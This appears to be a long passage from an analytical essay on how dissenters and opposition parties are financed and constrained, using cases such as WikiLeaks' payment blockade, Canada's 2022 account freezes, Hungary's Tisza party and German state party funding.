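This number makes more sense as a total for the whole wave of protests, with some people counted more than once, because it is too large for a single rally. If the state and private sectors together cover everybody, the indices in her appendix imply that middle-class state employees were about 12% of Muscovites. Raising their index from 1.18 to 2.13 would have increased turnout by 0.12 × 0.95, or about 11%. An 11% increase would equal 90,000 people only if the total were about 800,000, but even the organizers claimed only about 120,000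 for the largest rallies. Her model may produce a larger gap than this simple ratio does.

The interviews may also have missed some state employees, because anyone afraid of losing a state job had a good reason to refuse an interview at a rally. The interviewers did not record where the people who refused worked. If state employees refused more often, the true gap would be smaller than it looks. Rosenfeld's main analyses use the last two surveys, from September 2012 and January 2013. By then Vladimir Putin had returned to the presidency, the police had arrested protesters after clashes in May 2012, and parliament had raised the fines for illegal rallies. State employees may have been less cautious in December 2011.

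### Fear or shared interest

A state employee may stay away from protests because she fears for her job or because she benefits from the government's success. In 2012 Putin ordered large pay rises for teachers and doctors, who had reason to think that a different government might not fund the rises. Teachers also staffed many of the polling stations, so a protest against electoral fraud was partly a protest against their colleagues. A guaranteed income would let employees who fear for their jobs speak out, but it would not give those who are content with the government a reason to do so.

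Rosenfeld attributes the gap to people's own resources combined with what she calls selective incentives, which are rewards and punishments that individuals receive depending on whether they take part. These include the threat of dismissal and the hope of promotion. She controlled for ideology to try to rule out sincere belief that the government is right.

Polling from later in the decade also suggests that state and private employees held fairly similar opinions. The Conversation's *Backing Putin* (2019) reports that 68% of state employees and 69% of private ones wanted the state to have more power over the economy and politics. Trust in the president differed more, at 73% and 64%. If the two groups thought much the same but state employees protested half as often, fear or ambition explains the gap better than conviction does. However, the poll covered workers in general rather than professionals,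 and frightened people may not tell an interviewer what they think.

Rosenfeld's later work points the other way. In *State Dependency and the Limits of Middle Class Support for Democracy* (2020), she used the job histories of people in 27 post-communist countries and found that under autocracy a career in the state sector reduced support for democracy, especially among professionals. She argues that neither the kind of person who takes a state job nor dishonest answers can explain this. If she is right, a government that employs much of the middle class has less opposition to punish, because some of its employees no longer want a different system.

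Her two studies are compatible, since the first concerns who acts on a given set of views and the second how people come to hold them. The Venezuelan vote of 2024 is the clearest case of fear suppressing open opposition, because many people who would not risk opposing the government in public voted against it in secret. Venezuela's opposition checked the official count across most of the country, but Russia's could not, so Russian election results cannot show how many state employees were only pretending to support the government.

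The number of Russians with an independent income has probably been shrinking. According to Carnegie Endowment's *How the Moscow Protests Reveal a Schism in Russia's Middle Class* (2019), income from business fell from 15.2% of personal income in 2000 to 7.5% in 2018. In a 2018 survey it cites, 42% of people said they would rather be employed than work for themselves or start a business, but 45% wanted their children to own independent businesses.

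## Whether cheap digital communication is enough: WikiLeaks, Canada's convoy and Hungary

Copying a samizdat bulletin took days of typing, but anyone with a phone can now send a document to thousands of people for almost nothing. The American writer Clay Shirky argued in *Here Comes Everybody* (2008) that the internet had made forming a group so cheap that people could act together without first building and paying for an organization. If Shirky is right, most of the difficulties facing Friedman's campaigner disappear. He needs no paper mill, press or post office, and the six tenants can publish their case against the mayor and call a meeting from home.

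The internet also weakens Friedman's premise that a new cause cannot start on small gifts from many people. His clerk needed money to find and persuade donors, whereas asking for money online is nearly free. But dissenters still depend on a host for their website, a payment company for donations and a network to carry their messages. The argument also leaves out the first need, an income to live on, which dissenters still have even if they can publish for free.

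### WikiLeaks and the payment companies

At the end of November 2010 WikiLeaks, Julian Assange's website for leaked documents, began publishing about 250,000 American diplomatic cables. Amazon stopped hosting the site within days, reportedly under pressure from American politicians. PayPal cut off donations soon afterwards, and MasterCard and Visa followed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *WikiLeaks ditched by MasterCard, Visa. Who's next?* (2010). Bank of America and Western Union later did the same, and none of the companies was acting under a court order.

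MPR News' *Hackers strike at MasterCard to support WikiLeaks* (2010) quotes a PayPal vice-president who said the company froze WikiLeaks' account after seeing a State Department letter. The department had sent the letter to WikiLeaks, not PayPal, and it contained no instructions to payment companies. Like the film producers of 1947, the companies guessed what the government wanted. In January 2011 the Treasury said it did not have enough evidence to put WikiLeaks on its sanctions list, so the government could not then have used sanctions to order the cut-off the companies had already made.

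The cut-off did little to stop WikiLeaks publishing. It moved to other hosts, and within about a week volunteers had copied the site to more than a thousand other servers. But donations fell from about €100,000 a month in 2010 to €6,000 a month in 2011, according to WikiLeaks' own figures, reported in Finextra's *WikiLeaks ceases publishing to fight financial blockade as funds dwindle*. WikiLeaks put its total loss at up to €50 million, which is hard to believe. Losing that much at €94,000 a month would take more than forty years, so the estimate must assume that the surge in donations during the cables' release would have continued.

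In October 2011 Assange suspended publication to raise money. He said he needed $3.5 million for the next year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Wikilieaks says financial 'blockade' could put it out of business*. WikiLeaks resumed publishing that December with documents about companies that sell surveillance equipment. The blockade therefore interrupted publication for only weeks, but left WikiLeaks short of money for staff and lawyers for much longer.

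A card company knows who is paying whom, unlike Friedman's buyer of bread, who did not know who had grown the wheat. The company can also refuse a single recipient at almost no cost to itself. Competition did not help WikiLeaks much, because a small payment firm that wanted its business, as the King brothers had wanted Trumbo's scripts, would still have needed access to Visa's or MasterCard's network.

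WikiLeaks began accepting bitcoin, an electronic currency that people can send to one another without a bank, in June 2011. Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, had asked it not to because he feared the attention would destroy the young project. Bitcoin donations came to perhaps $30,000 in the first year, about as much as WikiLeaks had been receiving every eight days in 2010. But the currency's price then rose enormously, so bitcoin served WikiLeaks better as an investment than as a way of collecting donations. In 2017 Assange claimed a return of more than 50,000% and thanked the American government for it.

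Others found ways to use the ordinary card system. *WikiLeaks 'back open for donations' after banking blockade* (2012) reports that WikiLeaks reopened donations in July 2012 through Carte Bleue, a French affiliate of Visa. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Beyond blockade* describes how the American charity began taking donations on behalf of WikiLeaks' readers in 2012.

WikiLeaks also went to court. In July 2012, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *WikiLeaks scores big win against Visa*, an Icelandic court ordered the card companies' local partner to resume processing donations. Iceland's Supreme Court upheld the order the next year, and in 2019 a Reykjavik court awarded damages of about 1.2 billion krónur, nearly $10 million. These victories depended on a contract that the local partner had broken, so WikiLeaks would have had no such claim against a company that had refused it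 from the start. WikiLeaks asked the European Commission to treat the blockade as a breach of competition law, but the Commission declined to open an investigation.

The foundation stresses that no court had ruled that WikiLeaks broke the law, which was true during the blockade. In 2024 Assange pleaded guilty to conspiring to obtain and disclose American defence documents, in a deal that freed him from prison, but the payment companies had cut WikiLeaks off more than thirteen years earlier.

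### Donations and bank accounts in Canada

In late January 2022, Canadian truck drivers and their supporters drove to Ottawa to protest vaccination rules for drivers crossing the American border. They parked in the streets around Parliament for three weeks, and other protesters blocked border crossings. Blockades are at the edge of dissent as defined here, if not outside it, but the government's response also affected people who had only held placards or sent money.

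The convoy raised about C$10 million on the donation site GoFundMe in three weeks. GoFundMe paid out C$1 million, then announced on 4 February that it would withhold the rest because police reports showed that the protest had become an occupation. It refunded the donors. Supporters moved to GiveSendGo, an American Christian site, and gave more than US$8 million there before an Ontario court froze the money at the province's request.

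Hackers then published the names of about 90,000 GiveSendGo donors. An aide to an Ontario minister lost her job over a C$100 donation, and an Ottawa café owner temporarily closed her shop after receiving threats. The Yazoo City petitioners, by contrast, had known that their signatures would be public.

On 14 February the federal government declared a public order emergency, using the Emergencies Act for the first time since Parliament passed it in 1988. It told banks to freeze the accounts of people who took part in the banned assemblies or funded them. Banks needed no court order, and account holders could not sue them for complying. By 22 February they had frozen 206 accounts holding C$7.8 million. A public inquiry later put the total at about 280 accounts and C$8 million. The government ended the emergency on 23 February, and banks reopened most of the accounts within days.

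The banks froze only a small fraction of the protesters' accounts, but freezing an account both blocks money for the cause and stops the account holder from paying for food and rent, even if her employer and landlord don't care about her politics. Ministers also said that insurers would suspend cover on the protesters' trucks, much as insurers had cancelled the policies on Montgomery's car pool.

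Bitcoin helped the truckers a little. Supporters raised about C$1 million in bitcoin, and volunteers handed some of it out in envelopes containing the passwords. But the police sent exchanges a list of bitcoin addresses linked to the convoy, which made it harder to turn the coins into dollars.

In January 2024 Federal Court judge Richard Mosley ruled that the government had lacked the legal authority to invoke the Emergencies Act and had violated the protesters' rights. According to JURIST's *Federal court judge rules government lacked authority to invoke Emergencies Act* (2024), the regulations made it a crime to join an assembly that might reasonably lead to a breach of the peace, so they restricted the expression of non-violent protesters too. Mosley also held that the account freezes breached the constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure.

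The Federal Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal on 16 January 2026 (Mach, 2026, *FCA upholds 2024 ruling that Liberal government unreasonably invoked Emergencies Act*). Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) notes that the judges were unanimous and that courts in common law countries have traditionally deferred to governments that declare emergencies. The court agreed that the freezes were unconstitutional and that the government had not justified them, according to JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026). McCarthy Tétrault (2026), which represented the government, said the court had accepted its arguments on some other constitutional questions.

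The protesters won, but the first ruling came almost two years after a freeze that lasted about a week. A driver deciding in February 2022 whether to stay in Ottawa risked losing access to her money for an unknown period. Still, Canada's government had issued a legal order that judges could review. In the WikiLeaks case, the American government had issued no order to the payment companies, so WikiLeaks could sue only the companies and their partners.

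### Advertising and the Hungarian press

The Hungarian government gained control of much of the press largely through advertising, without banning the opposition's papers. Newspapers depend on advertisers, and the state, through its ministries, lottery and power company, was one of the largest. *Soft Censorship and State Capture in Hungarian Media* (Center for International Media Assistance, 2015) describes how Viktor Orbán's government, in office from 2010, used state advertising to support outlets owned by businesspeople close to his party, Fidesz.

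A government might advertise in a friendly paper for innocent reasons, such as the number or kind of people who read it. *Media Capture through Favor Exchange*, by the economists Szeidl and Szucs, therefore compared state-owned firms' advertising with private firms' advertising and with circulation. Under right-wing governments, but not left-wing ones, state firms gave far more of their advertising to politically connected newspapers and billboard companies than either comparison would predict. The published version (2021) used sudden changes in media ownership and similar events to rule out market explanations.

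In return, the papers covered corruption less. Lajos Simicska, who owned the conservative daily *Magyar Nemzet*, had been Orbán's friend since their youth but quarrelled with him publicly in February 2015. Szeidl and Szucs found that *Magyar Nemzet* covered corruption less than an opposition paper before the break, but not afterwards. Because they followed the same paper through the quarrel, its readers' tastes are unlikely to explain the change. *Magyar Nemzet* lost its state advertising, and Simicska closed it in April 2018, days after Fidesz won another election. He was rich enough to be a patron in Friedman's sense, but much of his fortune had come from state contracts.

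*State advertising as an instrument of transformation of the media market* examines this use of public money as part of the media policy of authoritarian and partly democratic governments generally. In late 2018, owners friendly to the Hungarian government gave more than 400 media outlets to a single foundation. By 2026, pro-government media made up over 80% of Hungary's traditional media, according to the *Citizen Election Report 2026* (2026) by Political Capital, a Budapest research institute, and five other civil society organizations. Hayek's many independent owners had nearly become one, although the state had not nationalized anything.

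Independent journalists moved online. Tech Policy Press' *Old Tricks, New Tech* reports that investigative outlets in Hungary, Turkey and Serbia kept going partly on revenue from platforms such as Google Ads. Others asked their readers for money, including Telex, a news site founded by journalists who resigned from the popular portal Index in 2020. These outlets had replaced an advertiser that wanted favourable coverage with readers and Google, whose advertising system did not depend on Orbán's opinion of them.

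### How Tisza paid for its campaign

Péter Magyar, a former insider of the Orbán system who had held jobs in state companies, became widely known in February 2024 through an interview on the YouTube channel Partizán. The interview drew more than two million views in a country of under ten million people. Four months later his party, Tisza, won about 30% of the Hungarian vote in the European Parliament election.

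The European Parliament paid the salaries of the seven Tisza politicians who won seats then, so Orbán could not take away their living. In October 2025 the parliament also refused to lift Magyar's immunity from prosecution. Some of the salary money probably helped to fund the party, since four of the seven are listed in its 2025 accounts as donors of between 2 and 2.5 million forints each.

Tisza's income in 2025 was 3.2 billion forints (about €9 million at the 2026 exchange rate), nearly all of it from donations. 24.hu's *Magyar Péter* (2026), citing figures that Magyar published, reports that more than 100,000 people gave. Gifts below 500,000 forints (about €1,400) made up 86% of the total. The largest donor was László Bige, a fertilizer manufacturer whose businesses had often clashed with Orbán's government. He gave 100 million forints, about 3% of all donations, so losing his gift would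 have made little difference to Tisza's income.

Small gifts also protected donors, because parties must publish the names only of people who give more than 500,000 forints. In January 2026 Magyar told journalists that many people had been afraid to give larger sums for this reason, 24.hu reported. He pointed out that the party would not have to name that year's large donors until May 2027, long after the election. Anonymity protected small donors much as the secret ballot protects voters, while the party itself remained public.

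The official campaign accounts show that the state was another source of money. Tisza had 2.43 billion forints for the campaign, according to mfor.hu's *Több mint kétmilliárdot költött a Tisza Párt a választásokra*. The state's campaign grant supplied 1.03 billion, and private donors gave 1.22 billion. According to Bódog (2026), in *A Tisza Párt több pénzből kampányolt*, the remaining 183 million was money that individual candidates had received for their local campaigns and passed to the party. If that was also state money, the state funded almost exactly half of Tisza's campaign against the government. A legal formula set the amounts, so Orbán's ministers had no say in whether Tisza got the money.

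Bódog notes that Fidesz's campaign account was missing from the official gazette. The account would have shown only part of the spending that helped the party. Political Capital and its partners describe billions of forints of public money spent on a government petition aimed at the opposition, letters with Orbán's portrait from the state electricity company, and a national bank advertising campaign with wording nearly identical to Fidesz's slogans. Parliament had abolished the limit on campaign spending in June 2025.

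In January Magyar estimated that a large party needed about 20 billion forints to compete. Tisza spent 3 billion in 2025 and 2.4 billion in the official campaign, together about a quarter of his estimate. On 12 April 2026 it won 53.2% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, against 38.6% and 52 seats for Fidesz, on a record turnout of nearly 80%. International observers called the election well organized but the campaign unfair, according to bne IntelliNews' *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority for Tisza*.

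### What cheap communication did for Tisza

The opposition already had the internet in 2022, when Fidesz won easily. Posting was free then too, but reaching people who did not already follow a page often meant buying advertisements, and Fidesz had the money to do so. Political Capital's *Miért vallhat kudarcot az államilag támogatott dezinformáció* (2026) puts spending by Fidesz and its allies before the platforms banned political advertising at €9.2 million, or 87% of all political advertising on the two main platforms. That is about as much as Tisza's total income for 2025.

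Meta and Google stopped selling political advertisements in the European Union in October 2025 because of new EU transparency rules. According to Tech Policy Press' *Orbán's Hungary Defeat Shows Disinformation Is Not a Political Magic Trick*, some analysts had feared that the change would hurt small parties and help extremists. In Hungary, it mostly took away Fidesz's advantage. Political Capital and its partners cite a count of nearly 900 accounts in which Fidesz politicians posted two to three times as much as Tisza's but got half the interactions.

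Tisza still needed to meet people in person. Magyar said most of its spending in 2025 went on large events, tours of the country and running costs. According to the election report, these tours had more influence than the government's media, but the party had to pay for halls, stages, sound equipment and travel. Political Capital and its partners also name the government's economic record as one of the main reasons for its defeat. Hungary had the highest inflation in the EU in 2023, and public services were getting worse. The smaller opposition parties that stood aside for Tisza gave up their state funding to do so. Cheap communication therefore helped a popular party reach voters, but the result doesn't show how well it would have served an unpopular one.

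### Tufekci on movements that grow too fast

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that cheap organizing weakens movements. Before the internet, organizers had to raise money, print leaflets and arrange transport before they could gather a crowd. This work taught them to make decisions together and settle disputes, gains she calls "network internalities". A movement that gathers its crowd through social media can skip this work, but then has no accepted way to negotiate or change its plans, which she calls a "tactical freeze".

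Tufekci's main example is the 2013 occupation of Gezi Park in Istanbul. Within days the protest had spread across Turkey, but when the government offered to talk, no one had the authority to accept or reject its terms for all the protesters. The police cleared the park soon afterwards. Tufekci also argues that politicians now learn less from the size of a crowd. A quarter of a million people marched in Washington in 1963 after months of preparation, which suggested that the organizers could also turn out voters. A crowd of the same size that gathered after a week of online posts may have no such organization behind it.

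Some data fit her account. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who keeps a widely used database of mass campaigns, found that non-violent campaigns against governments became more common after 2010 but succeeded less often. Their success rate fell from about 65% in the 1990s to less than 34% after 2010. The convoy also resembles Gezi, since it raised millions of dollars in a few weeks while its organizers argued over who spoke for it.

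But Chenoweth also found that average participation at a campaign's peak fell from 2.7% of a country's population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. If cheap organizing mainly produced large, undisciplined crowds, campaigns should have grown. Governments may also have learned how to handle protests, which would reduce success rates even if protesters were no weaker.

Protest movements also grew quickly without much organization before social media, as the Leipzig marches of 1989 did. The groups that had led the opposition won only 2.9% of the vote in the East German election of March 1990, and parties backed by West German money and staff won most of the rest. This supports Tufekci's distinction between filling a street and winning an election, but suggests that the internet is only one reason movements can do the first without the second.

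Tisza is the best recent evidence against a strong version of her argument. It grew out of one online interview faster than almost any party in Europe, and it won the parliamentary election. But it had two years between its first success and that election, and it spent them on the slow work of setting up local groups, choosing 106 candidates and touring villages. Movements that demand an immediate response from a government seldom have that much time to organize after they grow.

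### Shutdowns and AI-made campaigning

Governments that cannot control what people post can shut down the internet. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* counts a record 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024. Only some were aimed at dissent, since armed conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 cases. Tanzania's government cut off the internet for five days during the October 2025 election while security forces shot protesters. People still recorded the killings and sent the evidence abroad in small batches.

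Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* counts 916 shutdowns over seven years, about as many as Access Now counts in three, presumably because the two organizations define a shutdown differently. It found that 71% lasted a day or less. Even a short shutdown can do harm, because a protest planned for one afternoon can fail if nobody can find out where it is. Shutdowns can also backfire. In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms, and the protests that followed, some of them violent, brought the government down within days.

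Satellite internet gives dissenters a supplier outside the country, but governments have begun to interfere with it too. Access Now found 14 shutdowns directed at satellite services in 2025, up from four in 2024.

AI tools make campaign material cheaper to produce and may make persuasion cheaper too. Using simulations, Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues estimated in 2025 that persuading one American voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, compared with about $100 by ordinary campaign methods. They added that ordinary methods were still much easier to scale, because a campaign has to get voters to talk to the chatbot first.

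In Hungary the governing party, Fidesz, made the most use of the new AI tools. EDMO's *Hungary's 2026 election*, from a European network of disinformation researchers, reports that Fidesz used AI-generated content on a scale not yet seen in any other EU country. But the posts that got the most reactions were usually light, personal videos. AI made videos cheaper to produce, though the cost was already low for a party of that size, and it could not make voters want to watch them. A group as small as the six tenants would gain more from AI, because it could produce a decent leaflet or translation without a designer or translator.

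### Cheaper needs and new suppliers

Of the things dissenters need, publishing has become the cheapest. WikiLeaks kept the cables online even after it lost its host and most of its income. Reaching the public has also become cheaper, but dissenters now rely on platforms and network operators instead of newsagents and the post, and a richer opponent can often pay to be seen more. Calling a meeting is free, but Hungary's Tisza party still had to pay for the stage and the hall.

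Collecting money for a cause has become much easier, as Tisza's 100,000 donors show, but the money passes through a few payment companies, platforms and banks, any of which can stop it within days. Activists also still need as much money to live on as before. Tisza's leaders had salaries from Brussels, while the convoy's supporters learned that they could lose access to their bank accounts as quickly as their jobs.

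Whether these suppliers count as independent depends on whom the dissenter opposes. Tisza relied on American platforms and the European Parliament, and the Hungarian government had little power over either. WikiLeaks also relied on American companies, but they were subject to the government whose secrets it was publishing.

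## German state money for opposition parties, and Nordic press subsidies

Germany funds its opposition parties by a legal formula, as Hungary funded Tisza's campaign, but it pays them every year, including years without an election. Its rules are probably the most detailed answer in use to Friedman's objection that a state bureau funding dissenters would either pay everyone and run out of money or let officials pick their own opponents.

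### How Germany works out a party's payment

A party qualifies if it won at least 0.5% of the valid votes at the last national or European election, or 1% at the last election in any of the sixteen states. Bremen, the smallest state, cast about 253,000 valid votes in 2023, so roughly 2,500 votes there would have been enough.

The administration of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, then calculates the payment. According to the Bundestag's *Bericht des Statistischen Bundesamtes gemäß § 18 Absatz 2 Satz 4* (2026), a party gets €1.24 in 2026 for each of the first four million votes it won across its latest national, European and state elections, and €1.02 for each vote after that. The state adds 45 cents for every euro the party collected in membership fees, contributions from its elected representatives and private gifts, counting at most €3,300 per person per year. No party may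 receive more than it raised itself in the previous year, and all parties together may not receive more than €232,370,659. If their claims exceed that sum, every claim is reduced in proportion.

The Family Party, which wants parents to cast votes on behalf of their children, won 244,030 votes at the 2024 European election, or 0.61%. The table applies the 2026 rules to those votes. The figures for the party's gifts and income, and for the total claimed by all parties, are invented.

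| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 244,030 × €1.24 | €302,597 |
| Supplement on €120,000 of small gifts | €120,000 × 0.45 | €54,000 |
| Claim before limits | €302,597 + €54,000 | €356,597 |
| Own income of €150,000 | Claim falls to own income | €150,000 |
| All claims total €250 million | €150,000 × 232.37 ÷ 250 | €139,422 |

The Bundestag's *Festsetzung der staatlichen Mittel für das Jahr 2024* (2025) lists six parties whose payments the own-income limit reduced, including the Family Party and Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party that became the largest opposition party in 2025. At the 2024 rates, the AfD's 16.3 million votes were worth about €16.6 million before any supplement on gifts. According to the news article *Germany's AfD receives millions in public funding*, it received €12.78 million in 2025, so the limit probably cost it several million. For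 a party at the limit, another euro from a supporter can bring up to another euro from the state instead of 45 cents.

These two limits address Friedman's worry about the bureau's budget. More claimants reduce each payment but cannot increase the total. Friedman also thought people should have to sacrifice for their causes, and a German party gets no state money if its supporters give nothing, however many votes it has.

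The formula also adjusts for inflation, unlike Hamilton's clause on judges' pay. The overall cap and the rates per vote rise automatically each year with an index weighted 70% to consumer prices and 30% to public-sector pay.

Parties do not need officials' approval to receive the money. The Free Saxons, a far-right group that Saxony's domestic intelligence agency classes as extremist, won 52,100 votes in the state's 2024 election, which are worth €64,604 a year at the 2026 rates before the limits are applied. Die Linke (the Left Party), whose programme calls for an end to capitalism, has received state money for decades, so a capitalist state is funding opponents of capitalism, the reverse of Friedman's example. However, officials can stop payments to parties that miss the deadlines for filing their accounts. According to the Bundestag, the Animal Protection Party permanently lost its 2023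 money because it had not filed its 2022 accounts by the end of 2024. A small party run by volunteers is more likely to make this mistake than one with an accounts department.

Parties that win seats get more. The same news article puts each Bundestag member's allowance, staff and office costs at just under €540,000 a year. According to the Bundestag, opposition groups also receive a supplement of 15% on the basic amount and 10% on the amount per member. This money provides a living for a few dozen or a few hundred dissenters and their staff, but nothing for an ordinary party member who loses her job over her politics.

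### The first campaign

The formula pays parties for votes they have already won, so a new party has to find the money for its first campaign elsewhere. The state helps a little by letting German taxpayers recover half of a gift to a party, up to a yearly ceiling, even if the party has never stood for election. But only donors who owe income tax benefit, and the party must first persuade them to give.

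The Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance (BSW), founded in January 2024 by politicians who had left Die Linke, shows what a successful start required. It won 3,127,113 votes in the European election and three state elections that year. The Bundestag included it in the 2024 payments on the basis of its votes alone, which were worth about €3.7 million, but by then the party had already paid for its campaigns. A couple from Mecklenburg had given it about €5 million in the first months of 2024, which makes them patrons in Friedman's sense. Their gifts also counted as the party's own income, which made it easier to stay within the limit on state money. BSW's founders had seats in the Bundestag and the salaries that went with them, whereas the six tenants would have had neither large donors nor parliamentary salaries.

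In the national election of February 2025, BSW won 4.981% of the vote and missed the 5% threshold for seats by 9,529 votes. According to dpa-AFX's *Keine Neuauszählung* (2026), in October 2026 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the party's complaint about the count, and the party had entered only one of three state parliaments elected that autumn. BSW lost the salaries of its members of parliament, but the threshold for party funding is only 0.5%. Its 2025 votes alone entitle it to at least €2.5 million a year, if its own income is high enough. Established parties that do badly therefore have several years to recover, which newcomers don't get.

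### Cutting off Die Heimat

Germany does withdraw state funding from some opposition parties, and the Constitutional Court decides which ones. In January 2017 the court declined to ban the National Democratic Party (NPD), a neo-Nazi party. It found that the NPD wanted to abolish the democratic order but saw no sign that the party could succeed. Parliament amended the constitution later that year to let the court end a party's state funding without banning it. The government and both houses of parliament applied to use the new power against the NPD in 2019, and the case was the first of its kind, according to DW's *Top German court strips financing of extreme-right party*.

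The Federal Constitutional Court's *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding* (2024) sets out the tests for banning a party and for ending its state funding. To ban a party, the court must find that it seeks to undermine or abolish the free democratic basic order and might succeed. To end its funding, the court must find that the party is "oriented towards" undermining or abolishing that order. This requires significant, planned action, but the party need not have any chance of success. The judges found that Die Heimat wanted an authoritarian state based on an ethnic "people's community", and treated its regional branches, election campaigns and links with other extremists as evidence that it was working towards this. They unanimously excluded it from funding for six years.

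The ruling saved the state very little, because the party had won only 0.1% of the vote in 2021 and had already lost its entitlement to state money. The exclusion also ended tax relief on gifts to the party, which probably mattered more. The court treated the party's past success in winning enough votes to qualify for state money as a sign of its organization, and therefore as a reason to exclude it, which is awkward for other small parties.

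This procedure withdraws money specifically from dissent against the existing order, so its reach depends on what the protected order includes. In Germany that order includes human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, but not the economic system, so a party may campaign to nationalize industry and still receive state money. A socialist state that copied the German rules would have to leave public ownership out of its protected core to fund advocates of capitalism. The Soviet constitution of 1977 instead made socialist ownership the foundation of the economic system. Under a German-style test, Friedman's campaigner for capitalism would therefore have been denied state money, as Die Heimat was in Germany.

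### The AfD and its foundation

The court's 2024 ruling led to calls to use the same procedure against the AfD, according to Daily Sabah's *Neo-Nazi party defunding decision may set precedent for Germany's AfD*. At the time, the federal domestic intelligence agency classed the AfD as a suspected extremist organization. In May 2025 it raised this to confirmed extremist, then suspended the new label within days while the AfD challenged it in court. Neither label affects the party's own funding, because only the Constitutional Court can withdraw that funding. The Amadeu Antonio Stiftung, a foundation that campaigns against the far right, describes the principle as paying a party until its anti-constitutional aims are fully proven. The case against Die Heimat lasted four and a half years, according to Verfassungsblog's *Kein Geld ist auch eine Lösung* (2024).

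The dispute has instead centred on the party's foundation. Each established German party has a legally separate foundation that runs seminars, does research, keeps archives and awards scholarships. The state paid these foundations about €660 million in 2019, several times what it paid the parties themselves. For decades parliament's budget committee set the amounts after informal talks with the foundations. According to Haversath's *Zum Parteistiftungs-Urteil des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, no party outside the Bundestag had a recognized foundation.

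The AfD recognized the Desiderius Erasmus Foundation as its own in 2018, but the government rejected all the foundation's funding applications for 2018 to 2022, and the AfD sued. The Federal Constitutional Court's *State funding of political foundations must be based on a separate act* (2023) reports that the judges found a breach of the party's right to equal opportunities. They reasoned that a foundation's work helps spread its party's ideas, so funding six foundations but not the seventh changes the competition between parties. Parliament could exclude a foundation, but only under general criteria in a separate law, not through a list in the annual budget.

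The parties whose foundations were already receiving money then wrote the criteria. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Inneres und Heimat* (2023), the Social Democrats, Christian Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats proposed the bill, and the AfD proposed a rival one. Under the law that passed, a foundation qualifies once its party has entered the Bundestag as a full parliamentary group three times in a row. In a 1998 joint declaration, the funded foundations had suggested entry at successive elections as the test. The AfD met that test in 2021 but did not meet the new one until 2025. The entry rule is looser for a foundation that has already received money for two terms and whose party then drops out. A foundation must also guarantee that it supports the democratic order, which is judged on its work as a whole.

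Each foundation's share of the money depends on its party's average result over the last four Bundestag elections. For 2026 the AfD's foundation applied for €25.5 million out of at least €193.6 million, according to *Desiderius-Erasmus-Stiftung geht jetzt gegen Dobrindt vor* (2026), a report in the right-wing newspaper Junge Freiheit, for which the foundation's lawyer also writes. The AfD averaged about 12% over the four elections, which is roughly 13% of the combined average of the parties with foundations. The application is consistent with the rule, since 13% of the total is about €25 million.

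The formula determines how much the AfD foundation would get, but the interior ministry decides whether it qualifies. *DES-Förderung*, on the partisan website Opposition24, summarizes the government's answer to an AfD question in July 2026. The ministry had asked the domestic intelligence agency for reports on the foundation in December 2025 and April 2026. The other foundations received their 2026 funding notices on 18 May, while the government withheld the AfD foundation's share pending a decision. If the government refuses the funding, the money returns to the federal budget.

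The law sets no deadline for that decision. In April the foundation asked the Constitutional Court to order payment by 22 May, calling the wait a delaying tactic. The AfD raised the matter in parliament again in September, according to the Bundestag's *Prüfung der Förderfähigkeit der Desiderius-Erasmus-Stiftung* (2026). In late October *Unterzeichne*, a petition from the left-leaning campaign group Campact, was still urging the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, to refuse the money, which it put at €18 million a year.

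The ministry may have good reasons for doubt, and a refusal might well be lawful, but Verfassungsblog's *(Kein) Geld für die Desiderius-Erasmus-Stiftung* (2025) raises serious doubts about whether the loyalty test is precise enough and compatible with equal opportunities for parties. The foundation could contest a refusal, but a delay costs it a year's money and leaves it no decision to contest.

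The AfD's court victory in 2023 brought its affiliated foundation no back payment. According to junge Welt's *Urteil* (2026), a higher administrative court denied the foundation money for 2021 in March 2026, ruling that the old practice of funding foundations through the budget alone had been unconstitutional. The other six foundations had received their 2021 grants under that practice.

Grants without a formula are even easier to redirect. The federal programme "Demokratie leben!" pays for projects against extremism. MiGAZIN's *Demokratie leben* (2026) reported in November that the family minister, Karin Prien, was moving money from projects against racism and the far right to projects against antisemitism. *Exklusiv* (Augustin, 2026) reported that a senior official at her ministry had personally struck one project off the list. A new government is entitled to new priorities, but this is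 the kind of bureau Friedman had in mind, where groups that receive money must consider what the minister wants to hear.

### Newspapers in Norway and Sweden

Norway has subsidized newspapers since 1969. Most of the money goes to small local papers and to papers that come second in their market, which tend to fail because advertisers prefer the largest. The Norwegian Media Authority distributes roughly 400 million kroner a year under rules based mainly on circulation. To qualify, a paper must carry general news, have an editor whom the owner cannot overrule on content, and have a minimum number of paying readers, which was about a thousand for most of the scheme's history. Since 2021 a law has barred the ministry from instructing the authority about individual applications, and a separate board hears appeals.

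Maoists founded the Norwegian newspaper *Klassekampen* ("The Class Struggle") in 1969, and the party behind it held that ending capitalism would take an armed revolution. It is now an independent left-wing daily and one of the largest recipients of press subsidies in Norway. It gets roughly 40 million kroner a year, under rules that don't require any official to approve of its opinions.

Sweden's press subsidy dates from 1971, when the governing Social Democrats introduced it with the Centre Party's support. Both parties had newspapers that were losing money, so the motive was partly self-interested. But the rules favoured any paper that came second in its market, and in Stockholm that was the conservative *Svenska Dagbladet*. It became one of the largest recipients and went on opposing the Social Democrats. The Social Democrats' own newspaper group went bankrupt in 1992 despite the subsidy.

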